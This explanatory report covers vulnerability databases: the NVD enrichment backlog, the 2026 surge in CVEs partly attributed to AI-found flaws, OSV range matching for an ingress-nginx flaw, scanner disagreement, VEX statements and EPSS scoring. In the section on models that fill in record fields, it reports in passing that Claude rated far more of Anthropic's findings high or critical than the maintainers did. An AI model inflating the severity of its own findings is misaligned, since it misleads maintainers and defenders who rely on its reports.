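NIST (2026) says that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 it enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to three classes of vulnerability, which Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck’s Commitment to Expanding Access to Vulnerability Enrichment*, lists:

- those in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities
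- those in software that the US federal government uses
- those in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, which includes operating systems and web browsers

Other new records still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "Lowest Priority" and sets no date for enriching them. It also moved its entire backlog of unenriched records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record. A flaw in a booking system used only by clinics in Europe, for example, would probably not qualify for priority enrichment until attackers had exploited it.

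NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to records that already had one. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations submitting records were supplying scores. NIST officials had defended the second score as a check on biased submitters, but gave the Inspector General no evidence of bias. A vendor may also have information about its product that NVD analysts lack.

Records with no score at all are a bigger problem. Epoch AI uses the numbering authority's score or, if there is none, one from a third party such as CISA. It found no score from either source for 2% of the records published in November 2025 and 9% of those published in November 2026.

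### The catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities

CISA adds a vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and users can do something about it, such as install an update. Its severity score does not matter. Federal civilian agencies have two weeks to fix a listed vulnerability. The catalog can include only vulnerabilities that somebody has noticed being exploited, so a flaw's absence from it is weak evidence of safety.

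NIST has long put KEV vulnerabilities first, but the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General checked 226 of them and judged NIST's work late on 34%. The office chose the limit, counting work as late if it took more than one weekday. NIST has since adopted a similar goal of one business day.

### Counting to 100,000

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the CVE total for 2026 had passed 100,000 by 18 November. The total for all of 2025 was about 48,000. Forecasts for 2026 quickly went out of date. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 from FIRST, an association of security response teams. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the count had passed 67,000 by 18 September. Another forecaster then expected 96,000 by the end of the year.

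Different counters also get different monthly totals:

| Month in 2026 | Epoch AI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 5,045 |
| July | 9,756 | 10,477 |
| August | 12,252 | 10,740 |

Epoch AI counts records by the date the CVE programme published them. A record can appear weeks after the vendor announces the flaw, so counting by announcement date would put some flaws in an earlier month. Withdrawn records make little difference to the count. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* finds that the programme had published and then withdrawn only 85 of about 40,000 records labelled 2025.

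Counts based on published records also miss flaws that are "reserved but public". A numbering authority or researcher reserves an identifier, and someone uses it in a public advisory before the record is published. Often the requester has not sent in the details, according to MITRE's *Why is a CVE entry marked as RESERVED* (2017). The security firm Empirical Security found at least 1,983 such identifiers on 5 October 2026, some for flaws with an exploit already in circulation. Attackers can read the advisory, but tools that rely on the CVE list miss the flaw, and the NVD has no record to enrich. MITRE's *RBP Reporting* offers a form for reporting these cases, but someone has to notice them first.

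### How much of the growth comes from AI

CVE records have no standard tag for flaws that AI found, so nobody knows the true share. The Next Web reports that a VulnCheck study of the first half of 2026 attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery. That would be 3% of the 34,903 records Epoch AI counts for those six months. The real figure is almost certainly higher, because finders do not have to say which tools they used. Cloud providers also often fix AI-found flaws without requesting a CVE.

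The timing suggests a much larger share. Monthly totals averaged about 4,000 in 2025 and tripled between April and November 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In June, large vendors and major open-source projects published about 1,550 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, more than three times the record before that announcement, according to Epoch AI (2026). Microsoft, a partner in Project Glasswing, later published 1,408 vulnerabilities in one day, more than the 1,244 it published in all of 2025.

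But Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* points out that CVE counts were accelerating before AI, and changes in reporting can raise them too. After the Linux kernel's developers became a CVE numbering authority in February 2024, they began assigning CVEs to thousands of routine bug fixes.

According to Epoch AI's totals, records increased by 20% from 2024 to 2025. Another 20% increase would have brought the 2026 total to about 57,000, but it had reached 109,348 by 5 December. AI is the most obvious explanation for the extra 52,000, which is nearly half the year's records. This is a rough estimate of AI's effect, because some of the extra records may come from changes in reporting and AI may also have found some of the 57,000.

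### Google's comparison of AI-found flaws with others

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) compares flaws that AI probably found with the rest. The headline result is that AI-found flaws are about twice as likely to allow remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run programs on someone else's machine over a network. The risk ratings are Google's own, not CVSS scores:

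| | Probably found by AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

AI-found flaws are more often medium risk and less often low risk than other flaws, but the share above medium appears to be about the same in both groups. Google attributes much of the difference to researchers pointing their agents mostly at critical infrastructure. Companies may also be quicker to publicise AI's part in an impressive find. Nearly all the recent AI-found vulnerabilities in curl, which people have searched heavily for years, were low severity.

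Google also recorded attackers exploiting 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* that the monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18. The average for zero-days rose from 8 to 11, so the average for already known vulnerabilities must have risen from about 2.5 to 7. Google says it is possible that attackers are using language models to study patches and published exploits.

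It is less clear whether attackers favour flaws found by AI. One group of attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week. Google calls such cases an early indicator rather than an established trend. VulnCheck knows of attacks on 14 of the 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities in its data (1.3%), roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities. Google puts the share of 2026 vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited at 0.23%, so these rates are comparable only within one firm's data.

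### Models that fill in the fields

NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI tool that NIST is developing to enrich records. The announcement for NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) promises early results from an enrichment agent but contains no accuracy figures.

The Inspector General's office ran a small test of severity scoring. Three of its security specialists scored a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two working separately on each one. The two chose exactly the same ratings for 8 of 69 vulnerabilities, or 12%. An AI model was about as inconsistent.

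The 12% agreement rate makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because a CVSS 3.1 base score combines eight ratings and a single difference counted as a mismatch. Two people who agreed on each rating 77% of the time would agree on all eight about 12% of the time, if their disagreements were independent. NIST also replied that its own analysts train for months and that it double-checks every score.

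Inconsistent human scores make a model's accuracy hard to measure. *VLAI* (2025) presents a model trained on scores from CVE records, GitHub advisories and vendors' data to predict a flaw's severity from its description. If two experts would score a flaw differently, the model may be marked wrong for agreeing with one of them. A model can also be consistent but biased. Claude, for example, rated far more of Anthropic's findings high or critical than the maintainers did.

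Product names look like a better place to start than scores, because they take more of the analysts' time and a person can check a proposed name and version range against the vendor's advisory. A wrong name would still cause a scanner to flag the wrong product.

### Proposed repairs

In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database, in a request with 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). It asked how to make AI-driven decisions auditable and what part AI should play in fixing flaws, according to CyberScoop's *NIST wants to overhaul its vulnerability database for the AI age*. Tyler Reguly of the security firm Fortra told Poireault that he would not yet trust AI to repair critical systems. DARPA's competition supports his caution, because human reviewers later rejected patches that had passed every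 automatic test.

In September, CISA published a quality framework for the CVE programme that covers governance, participation, infrastructure and the content of records. Possible measures include the share of records that meet set criteria and how often records need correcting after publication. CISA has set no targets or deadlines. The second measure could reward a numbering authority for never correcting its mistakes.

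The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, wants deeper changes. It and the Software Safety Institute replied to NIST with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, in which Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek propose four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system. The think tank's earlier *CVE at a Crossroads* argued for separating the assignment of identifiers from other work on vulnerabilities, for funding from more governments, philanthropies and industry, and for giving governments outside the US a say.

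The NVD lost about half its budget when one agency withdrew, which supports the case for funding from more sources. Separating the identifiers would not have prevented the backlog, because the CVE programme kept issuing them while enrichment stalled.

In July the Treasury took charge of Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse through which government and companies share information about AI threats. CyberScoop reports that it is unclear how this will work with the NVD. NIST and CISA already had trouble coordinating. The Inspector General found at least 21,000 cases in which both agencies had used the same contractor for the same enrichment task.

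## Vulnerability databases for cloud-native applications: following one container image

The National Vulnerability Database lists flaws by product, but an online service may contain hundreds of free software packages that nobody sells as products. Other databases list flaws by package, and scanners compare those lists with the software a company runs.

Suppose the operators of the invented photo-sharing website run it as a cloud-native application. They have split it into small programs, such as one for uploads and one for email, that run on rented machines. They can replace each program, or run more copies of it, separately from the others. Each program comes in a container image, which bundles it with the files it needs, including libraries and parts of an operating system. An image consists of layers, each holding the files that one build step added or changed. Developers usually start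 from layers that someone else built, so they may not know everything an image contains. Kubernetes, an open-source system, runs the images as containers on a group of machines called a cluster and restarts any containers that fail.

Visitors' requests first reach ingress-nginx, a program that passes each one to the right part of the site. According to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026), about half of cloud-native environments relied on it in January 2026, although for years its only maintainers had been one or two people working in their free time. The website's operators run version 1.11.4 and scan its container image.

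### From an image to a list of matches

A typical scan has five steps:

1. The scanner opens each layer and lists the components it recognises. This list is a software bill of materials (SBOM).
2. It gives each component a name that vulnerability databases use.
3. It looks up the advisories for that name.
4. It compares the installed version with the versions that each advisory gives as affected.
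5. It reports the matches, usually with a severity and the version that contains the fix.

Because the scanner doesn't run the program or read its code, it can find only known vulnerabilities, and a match means only that the vulnerable code is probably present.

A simplified version of the ingress-nginx image has three layers:

| Layer | How a scanner recognises the contents | Where it looks for flaws |
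|---|---|---|
| Alpine Linux, including OpenSSL | Alpine's own list of installed packages | Alpine's security database |
| The web server NGINX, which the project compiled from source | No package list mentions it | Possibly nowhere |
| The controller, a program in the language Go | Data that Go stores inside the finished program | GitHub's and Go's databases |

Scanners can miss vulnerabilities in the second layer. *Vulnerability Scanning*, part of the manual for the widely used free scanner Trivy, states that Trivy supports Linux vendors' official packages but not independently compiled ones.

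### Introduced and fixed versions

Each database once had its own format, so a scanner needed separate code to read each one. The Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) format solved much of this problem. It began as a way to report flaws that OSS-Fuzz had found (Chang and Catlin, 2023, *Getting to know the Open Source Vulnerability (OSV) format*). By May 2023, 18 software ecosystems had adopted it for 44,000 advisories. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* now covers software including Debian, Ubuntu, Alpine, Python, Go and the Linux kernel.

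GitHub's Advisory Database, which covers packages from most popular programming languages, has been available in this format since 2022. Anyone can propose a correction, and people had proposed more than 1,800 by May 2023.

An OSV record lists the events in a flaw's history. An "introduced" event marks the first version with the flaw, and a "fixed" event marks the first version that no longer has it. If a flaw was introduced in version *i* and fixed in version *f*, version *v* is affected when *i* ≤ *v* < *f*.

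Many projects maintain two series of releases at once, so one flaw can have several such ranges. GitHub's record for CVE-2025-1974, a serious flaw in ingress-nginx, contains these events:

- introduced in 0, which means that every earlier version is affected
- fixed in 1.11.5
- introduced in 1.12.0-beta.0
- fixed in 1.12.1

*Open Source Vulnerability format* (Chang and Cox, 2023) gives the matching rule as a short algorithm. The scanner starts from "not affected" and goes through the events in order. It changes the verdict to "affected" if the installed version is at or above an "introduced" version, and back to "not affected" if the installed version is at or above a "fixed" version.

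The website's version, 1.11.4, has passed only the first event, so it is affected. Version 1.12.0 has passed the first three and is also affected, even though it is higher than the fixed version 1.11.5. Version 1.12.1 has passed all four and is not affected. The scanner also has to sort versions numerically rather than alphabetically, so that 1.9.0 comes before 1.11.5, and put a beta before the finished release.

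Some records use a "last affected" event instead of a "fixed" one. OSV's quality guidelines discourage this because it leads scanners to miss flaws. If a record gives 2.1 as the last affected version and the maintainers then release 2.2 without fixing the flaw, a scanner would treat 2.2 as unaffected. If the record instead gave 2.3 as the fixed version, the scanner would correctly flag 2.2.

### Package URLs and product names

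Version matching works only if the scanner and the database use the same name for a package. Package databases use package URLs, which give the ecosystem first and then the package. The one for ingress-nginx is `pkg:golang/k8s.io/ingress-nginx`. The ecosystem matters because JavaScript's and Python's package collections each have a different library named "zlib".

The NVD uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) names, which identify a vendor and a product. They suit firmware, network equipment and commercial software, most of which has no package URL. But *About vulnerability data sources*, from the free component-tracking tool Dependency-Track, calls them "a poor fit for open source packages".

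*The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (Mandl and Mandl, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Log4j, a Java logging library. The same component can appear as the file `log4j-core-2.14.1.jar`, as the package `org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core`, and as the NVD product "log4j" by the vendor "apache". The product name also covers other parts of Log4j, so a scanner that matches only that name may report Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in log4j-core, in a program that contains only those other parts.

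### CVE-2025-1974 in eight places

Under certain conditions, CVE-2025-1974 lets someone who can reach a cluster's internal network run code inside ingress-nginx without logging in. In a default installation, ingress-nginx can read every password and key stored in the cluster. The Kubernetes project rated the flaw's severity 9.8 in the CVE record it wrote, *CVE-2025-1974* (MITRE, 2025).

Four public records give four different sets of affected versions. The GitHub advisory appears as OSV's *GHSA-mgvx-rpfc-9mpv* (2025). Bitnami, which distributes ready-made packages of open-source software, supplied OSV's *BIT-nginx-ingress-controller-2025-1974* (2025). The fourth record is Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025). Applying the matching rule to each gives these results:

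| Version | CVE record | GitHub | Bitnami | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11.4 | affected | affected | affected | affected |
| 1.11.5 | clear | clear | affected | affected |
| 1.12.0-beta.0 | clear | affected | clear | affected |
| 1.12.0 | affected | affected | affected | affected |
| 1.12.1 | clear | clear | clear | affected |

GitHub's entry looks the most accurate. The beta almost certainly has the flaw, because it came out before 1.12.0, which has it. Bitnami lists 1.11.7 as the fixed version instead of 1.11.5, which may be right for its own package but would cause a false alarm for the Kubernetes project's image.

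Go's record has no fixed version, so it marks every release as vulnerable. The fixed version is probably missing because Go expects release labels like "v1.11.5", but the project uses "controller-v1.11.5". Go's database keeps the correct ranges in a separate field, which Go's checking tool, govulncheck, ignores. According to Go's documentation, its security team reviews every report, but OSV's copy of this record, *GO-2025-3567* (2025), has the status "unreviewed".

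The labels can also cause a false alarm with GitHub's record. When Go can't find a usable release label, it gives a program a version number that starts with 0.0.0, followed by the date of the code. Any such number comes before 1.11.5, so a scanner that read it from a fixed copy of ingress-nginx would wrongly report the copy as affected.

OSV's *CVE-2025-1974* (2025), an automatic conversion of the CVE record, has no package name. It gives the affected range as points in the project's code history and lists the website's version only under labels such as "controller-v1.11.4". A scanner that looks up the package URL will not find this record unless it follows the cross-references from GitHub's record. The conversion also copied a typo that breaks the CVE record's only link to the project's account of the flaw.

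Three other sources add little to a scan. Debian doesn't distribute ingress-nginx, so Debian's *CVE-2025-1974* contains only the public description and the note "NOT-FOR-US". Kubernetes' *Official CVE Feed* includes the project's own new vulnerabilities within minutes or hours, but it gives only an identifier, a title and a link for each. NVD's *CVE-2025-1974 Detail* (2025) had neither a severity score from NVD staff nor any product names when it last changed, in June 2026. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1974* (2025) lists its NVD status as "Deferred", so NVD staff may never add them.

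### How Trivy and Grype combine the records

Scanners such as Trivy and Grype merge many of these sources into one database, which they download regularly. Trivy's documentation gives an interval of six hours.

The source Trivy uses depends on how a component was installed. For example, according to Trivy's *Data source*, if Amazon Linux's package manager installed a Python package, Trivy uses only Amazon's advisories. For a Python package from anywhere else, it uses a database of Python packages. According to Anchore's *Data sources*, Grype also uses the Linux vendors' data and GitHub's advisories, but it adds the NVD, which it matches by product name. Matching by name can catch flaws in software that no package database covers, but it can also match the wrong product.

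The choice of source also affects the reported severity. Trivy uses a Linux vendor's rating over the NVD's when both exist, because the vendor knows how it builds and distributes the software. If no source has a rating, Trivy shows "unknown".

Other tools handle missing scores differently. In spring 2025, Snyk's *CVE-2025-1974 Affecting ingress-nginx-controller-1.11 package* (2025) rated the flaw "low" by default until scores arrived, although the Kubernetes project had already published a score of 9.8. A team that looked only at high and critical findings would have missed it. Labelling unscored flaws "unknown" is safer, provided that someone reviews them.

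### Backports, embedded copies and fixes that never happened

Linux distributions often backport fixes, which means they repair an old version instead of moving to a new one. Suppose the invented library fixed its caption flaw in version 2.4. Debian still ships version 2.1, so its maintainers add the missing line to that version and call the result 2.1-4. A scanner that uses the library's own advisory would raise a false alarm because 2.1-4 is below 2.4. Debian's tracker would list 2.1-4 as the fixed version, which is why Trivy relies on the distribution for such packages. But if Debian has not yet assessed a flaw, the scanner has nothing to match.

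Embedded code causes the opposite error. If the developers of the upload service had copied the caption routine into their own program, no package list would mention the library, so a scanner would report nothing. Repackaging also causes false alarms. *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) cites a study that tested scanners on Java libraries that developers had patched, recompiled or bundled together. Only 34% of the 2,505 findings were correct.

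Sometimes the record itself is wrong. Kubernetes' *Reconciling the Past* (2026) reports that the CVE records of three flaws from 2020 and 2021 listed a fixed version, although the project had never fixed them. As a result, scanners wrongly reported newer clusters as unaffected. The mistake was discovered when the project began producing OSV files.

The project does not plan to fix the three flaws, because the fixes would break features that people use. One flaw lets a user with certain permissions direct traffic to parts of a cluster they should not be able to reach. Administrators can reduce the risk by restricting those permissions. The project corrected the records on 1 June 2026, after which scanners may have reported five-year-old flaws as new. Mooney warns in *How to manage risk from unfixed Kubernetes CVEs* that running an affected version doesn't necessarily mean a cluster is exposed,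 since each flaw also requires particular permissions, features and network access.

The Kubernetes project planned to retire ingress-nginx in March 2026 and release no security fixes afterwards. A flaw discovered since then would have an "introduced" event but no "fixed" one. Trivy has an option that hides vulnerabilities without a fix, which many teams find convenient because there is no update to install. For ingress-nginx, this option would hide the findings that should make a team switch to other software.

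### Seven scanners on 48 images

Churakova and colleagues measured how often scanners agree. They ran seven free tools on 48 images from Docker Hub, a public collection. They picked 32 at random, then added the eight with the most known vulnerabilities and eight that Docker Hub listed as having none.

The tools' totals ranged from 191 findings for Vexy to 18,680 for DepScan. Every tool also reported findings in the eight supposedly clean images.

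To compare two tools, the researchers divided the number of findings both reported by the number at least one reported. If two scanners each report ten findings and share eight, they report 12 different findings in total, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Trivy and Grype had the highest overlap, at 0.694. Trivy and Snyk were next, at 0.379, and Snyk and Vexy had no findings in common. No finding appeared in all seven tools' results.

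Some of this disagreement comes from naming. The same flaw can have a CVE number, a GitHub number and a Snyk number, and the researchers counted these as different findings. When they counted only findings with CVE numbers, the overlap between Trivy and Grype rose to 0.76. But about 98% of all findings had CVE numbers, so naming cannot explain most of the disagreement.

The databases that the tools use seem to matter more. Churakova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between how much two tools' databases overlapped and how much their findings did. The seven tools form only 21 pairs, and the calculation used the databases' names rather than their contents. Still, the correlation fits the ingress-nginx records, where a scanner's result for version 1.11.5 depends on which database it uses.

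The researchers also claim to have ruled out the SBOM as an explanation. They gave several tools the same list of components, expecting closer agreement if differing lists had been the problem. For Trivy and Grype, the opposite happened:

| What Trivy and Grype scanned | Overlap in findings |
|---|---|
| The images themselves | 0.694 |
| An SBOM made by Trivy | 0.101 |
| An SBOM made by Grype | 0.097 |
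| An SBOM made by DepScan | 0.044 |
| An SBOM made by Docker Scout | 0.026 |

This looks more like evidence that SBOMs are part of the problem. Trivy's findings from its own SBOMs overlapped by only 0.551 with its findings from the images, so the tool evidently lost or changed information when it wrote the SBOMs and read them back. A company that sends its customers an SBOM cannot assume that their scanners will find what its own scanner found.

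Two tools that share a database also share its mistakes, so they can agree and both be wrong. Nobody had a complete list of the flaws in the 48 images, though collections of containers with working attacks, such as CVE-GENIE, could supply part of one. Churakova and colleagues recommend using several scanners that tend to disagree, which should catch more flaws but also produce more false alarms to review.

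### Narrowing the list with reachability analysis

Reachability analysis checks whether an application can run the vulnerable code that a scanner has matched. The usual method is to build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and look for a path from the program's starting point to the vulnerable function.

*Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026) collects earlier results on how much this helps. In one study, removing unreachable code cut the false positives of npm audit, a scanner for JavaScript packages, by 81%. In another, fewer than 1% of the packages in Maven, the main Java collection, had a path to a vulnerable function in another package. That figure is for individual libraries, and an application that combines hundreds of them is more likely to reach a vulnerable function.

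The analysis requires the name of the vulnerable function. Go's database has a field for this, but the Go record for CVE-2025-1974 omits it. A call graph may also miss a function that a program looks up by name at run time, or one written in another language. A graph of ingress-nginx's Go code wouldn't cover NGINX, which is written in C.

### When "not affected" is wrong

Suppliers can pass on the result of such an analysis as a VEX document. For example, Chainguard, a company that sells container images, declares one of its ingress-nginx packages unaffected by CVE-2025-1974 in *CGA-8jqr-j29f-8f73*. The company says the vulnerable code is not present because the flaw "is fixed in 1.11.5+" and the package contains version 1.15.7.

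The verdict is right, but the reason given for it would also apply to version 1.12.0, which is above 1.11.5 and vulnerable. Chainguard's *CGA-372g-3vwr-882m* lists a package from the 1.13 series as "under investigation", although every 1.13 release should be later than both fixes. This is probably only because nobody has completed the advisory.

A VEX statement can also become false after someone writes it. For people who can't update immediately, the CVE record suggests switching off the component that checks new settings before ingress-nginx accepts them. If the website's operators did this, they could truthfully declare that version 1.11.4 was unaffected because the vulnerable code could not run. A year later, a colleague who wanted the checks back might switch the component on again. The image, its version number and the VEX document would all be unchanged, but the website would be vulnerable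 again.

The seven tools that Churakova and colleagues tested produce VEX reports automatically, largely by matching versions, so a status of "affected" from such a tool adds little to an ordinary match. Five of the tools gave each finding a status, and on the 32 random images the number marked "affected" ranged from 1,266 for Docker Scout to 7,767 for Trivy.

### Risks without a CVE record

Many weaknesses in cloud systems come from how customers configure products, not from flaws in the products themselves. If the photo website's operators accidentally let the public read the storage that holds private photos, every component may still be up to date and working as designed. CVE records describe faults in software, so they don't cover one customer's settings.

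Flaws in a cloud provider's own service often have no CVE record either, because the provider repairs its machines and customers have nothing to install. But customers may still need to act. In 2021 the security firm Wiz discovered a flaw in Cosmos DB, Microsoft's hosted database service, that exposed customers' access keys. Microsoft fixed the service and advised customers to replace their keys, but the flaw had no CVE number for a scanner to look up. In 2024 Microsoft announced that it would start issuing CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services, even when customers don't need to act.

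Cloud security posture management products look for dangerous settings by checking a customer's cloud configuration against rules such as "no storage should be open to the public". Pathak (2026), in *Demand-Driven Vulnerability Detection for Cloud Security Posture Management*, points out that experts have to write any rule that does more than match a software version, and that this typically takes them several working days after a flaw becomes public.

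Pathak proposes creating the rules automatically. When a new vulnerability matches something the customer runs, the system combines the record's conditions, such as exposure to the internet, into a rule and applies it at once. In tests with real NVD and CISA data but invented cloud systems, this took tens of microseconds once the data had arrived. But the method requires records with complete product and configuration fields, so the NVD's record for CVE-2025-1974, which has no product names, would not produce a rule. The system also misses risks that no catalogue describes, including many bad settings.

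### Agents that judge cloud findings

A rule cannot account for the full context of the setting it checks. Goldberg and Engelberg examined 599 rules from commercial products and found that, across 99,073 findings, each rule always assigned the same severity. They also cite a study of more than 1,000 storage areas in which over 80% of the standard warnings about public access were false alarms.

Language models can examine the system around a vulnerable component. One reported test used a cluster built with problems that depended on how its parts were connected. Giving a model information about those connections raised the share of its repairs that were correct from 11.1% to 78.0%. In VEX-Bench, agents read an application's code to decide whether a vulnerability in one of its components affects it. The best agents have an F1 of about 80%. An agent with 80% precision and 80% recall would wrongly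 clear one in five affected applications, too many for a VEX document that customers rely on without checking.

Goldberg and Engelberg, who work for Sola Security, tested an agent that re-grades findings from other companies' products. For each finding, the agent first suggests how an attacker might exploit it. The agent then searches a map of the customer's machines, networks and accounts, along with data from other security tools, for anything that would help or stop the attacker.

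In one example, a firewall rule lets any address connect to a port meant for administrators, which the original product rates as high severity. The agent finds that the rule applies only to load balancers, which distribute traffic between machines, and that none of them accepts connections from the internet. It lowers the severity only to medium, because someone already inside the network could still connect.

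The researchers ran the agent on 9,967 findings that two commercial platforms had rated high in eight companies' live systems. The agent changed the severity of three in four, usually lowering it. In about half the cases, the deciding evidence was outside the resource the platform had flagged.

Only 4,772 of the re-graded findings depended on a fact that the cloud provider's systems could confirm. Independent checks of the live systems confirmed the deciding fact for 99.4% of the findings they could settle. This is a good result for a language model's factual claims, but it doesn't measure how often the new severity was right. For example, the model may be correct that a load balancer is internal, but the finding may still deserve a high rating if many people can get into the network.

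The agent's instructions also favour lower ratings. A single protective measure is enough to lower a severity, but to raise one, the agent needs evidence that the problem is worse than usual and must also check that nothing else blocks the attacker. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the downward shift reflects exaggerated warnings and how much reflects the instructions. Every finding in the test was initially rated high, so the results don't show how many findings rated medium should have been high. The researchers ran the agent only once on each finding, and it might give different answers a second time.

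## Predicting which vulnerabilities will be attacked: EPSS

Even after discarding false alarms, a large company usually has more known vulnerabilities than it can fix. The security firms Kenna Security and Cyentia tracked hundreds of companies and found that the companies fixed about 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a month. Attackers use only a small share of all vulnerabilities, so it matters a great deal which ones a company fixes first.

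The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses records of past attacks to estimate which vulnerabilities attackers will try to exploit next. FIRST, the association of security response teams, publishes the scores for free, and the firm Empirical Security trains the model.

### What a score means

An EPSS score is the estimated probability that the project's data partners will record at least one attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. According to FIRST, an attempt counts even if it fails or the target does not have the vulnerability.

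Suppose the caption flaw in the invented image library has a score of 0.10. If EPSS is accurate, attackers somewhere in the world will try to exploit about one in ten vulnerabilities with that score within 30 days. The score does not mean that the unpatched office printer has a 10% chance of being attacked.

Few vulnerabilities score even 0.10. In December 2022, 7.3% of all published vulnerabilities scored 0.088 or more. EPSS therefore publishes a percentile next to each probability to show how the vulnerability ranks among the others.

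### From attack records to a daily score

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed public account of the model and describes version 3. The labels came from Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation. They run intrusion sensors, which compare network traffic with signatures (patterns typical of particular attacks), and honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attackers.

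For each vulnerability, the researchers recorded the days on which any of these sources detected an attempt. If sensors detected attacks on the caption flaw only on 3 and 19 March, the correct prediction would be "yes" on 1 March and "no" on 20 March. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sources detected attempts against 12,243 vulnerabilities, 6.4% of all those published.

The model tries to predict these answers from 1,477 features of each vulnerability:

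| Kind of feature | Number |
|---|---|
| Vendor of the affected product | 1,096 |
| Type of weakness | 188 |
| Phrases in the description, such as "remote attacker" | 147 |
| Number and type of references in the CVE record | 17 |
| CVSS ratings | 15 |
| Whether particular security-testing tools check for the flaw | 4 |
| Whether exploit code is on Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit | 3 |
| Whether it is on one of three lists, including CISA's KEV catalog | 3 |
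| Mentions on Twitter over 7, 30 and 90 days | 3 |
| Age | 1 |

Version 3 uses boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts vulnerabilities into groups through a series of tests, such as whether exploit code is public and whether the flaw is more than a year old. Training starts with one tree and adds others, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. Trees can account for combinations of features. For example, public exploit code may matter a lot for a flaw that attackers can reach over the internet but very little for one that requires physical access. Jacobs and colleagues also tried a neural network, which did slightly worse.

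Published exploit code had more influence on the scores than any other kind of feature. The single most influential feature was the number of references in the CVE record.

The scores also have to be calibrated, meaning that attackers should later try to exploit about 20% of the vulnerabilities that score 0.2. Version 3 came close to this across the whole range. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.016. Jacobs and colleagues call this "objectively very low", but it is low partly because attacks are rare. Giving every vulnerability the average probability of about 4% would have resulted in a Brier score of about 0.04.

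The model recalculates every score daily from the latest features, which do not include recent attacks. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. Scores that rose with each new attack would reveal data that the partners sell. Sensors also miss many attacks, so a model that relied on recent detections would score a vulnerability too low when nobody had detected an attack on it. Because the model leaves out recent attacks, a vulnerability may have a modest score while attackers are exploiting it. FIRST says EPSS "works best just below the obvious" and advises users to put evidence of exploitation ahead of the score.

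### Five versions

The first version of EPSS was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability.

| Version | Released | Features | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | 16 | Predicted attacks in the first year after publication |
| 2 | February 2022 | 1,164 | Boosted trees, a 30-day forecast and central daily scoring |
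| 3 | March 2023 | 1,477 | More sources of attack data and better tuning |
| 4 | March 2025 | not given | Attack data from malware and from monitoring software on individual computers |
| 5 | 15 June 2026 | not given | Better recognition of exploit code, new calibration |

The developers compare versions by the area under the precision-recall curve. They draw the curve by lowering the score cut-off in steps and plotting precision against recall at each one. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random one has an area equal to the share of vulnerabilities that attackers tried to exploit.

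On data from December 2022, EPSS version 1 scored 0.300, version 2 scored 0.429 and version 3 scored 0.779. Ranking by CVSS scored 0.051, barely better than chance. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, 23% higher than version 4's 0.514 on the same data.

The scores of 0.779 for version 3 and 0.633 for version 5 come from different tests, so they aren't comparable. A random ranking would have scored about 0.04 in December 2022 but only 0.025 in May 2026, so the second test was harder. The sources of attack data had also changed in between. The company that trains the model ran the version 5 test.

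### Effort, efficiency and coverage

FIRST describes any rule for choosing what to fix with three percentages:

- **Effort** is the share of all vulnerabilities that the rule selects.
- **Efficiency** is the share of the selected vulnerabilities that attackers then try. It is another name for precision.
- **Coverage** is the share of the vulnerabilities attackers try that the rule had selected. It is another name for recall.

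An example from FIRST used 139,473 vulnerabilities that had a CVSS version 3 score on 1 October 2023. Over the next 30 days, sensors detected attempts to exploit 3,852 of them.

| | CVSS of 7 or above | EPSS of 0.1 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 80,024 | 3,735 |
| Selected, and then tried by attackers | 3,166 | 2,435 |
| Effort | 57.4% | 2.7% |
| Efficiency | 4.0% | 65.2% |
| Coverage | 82.2% | 63.2% |

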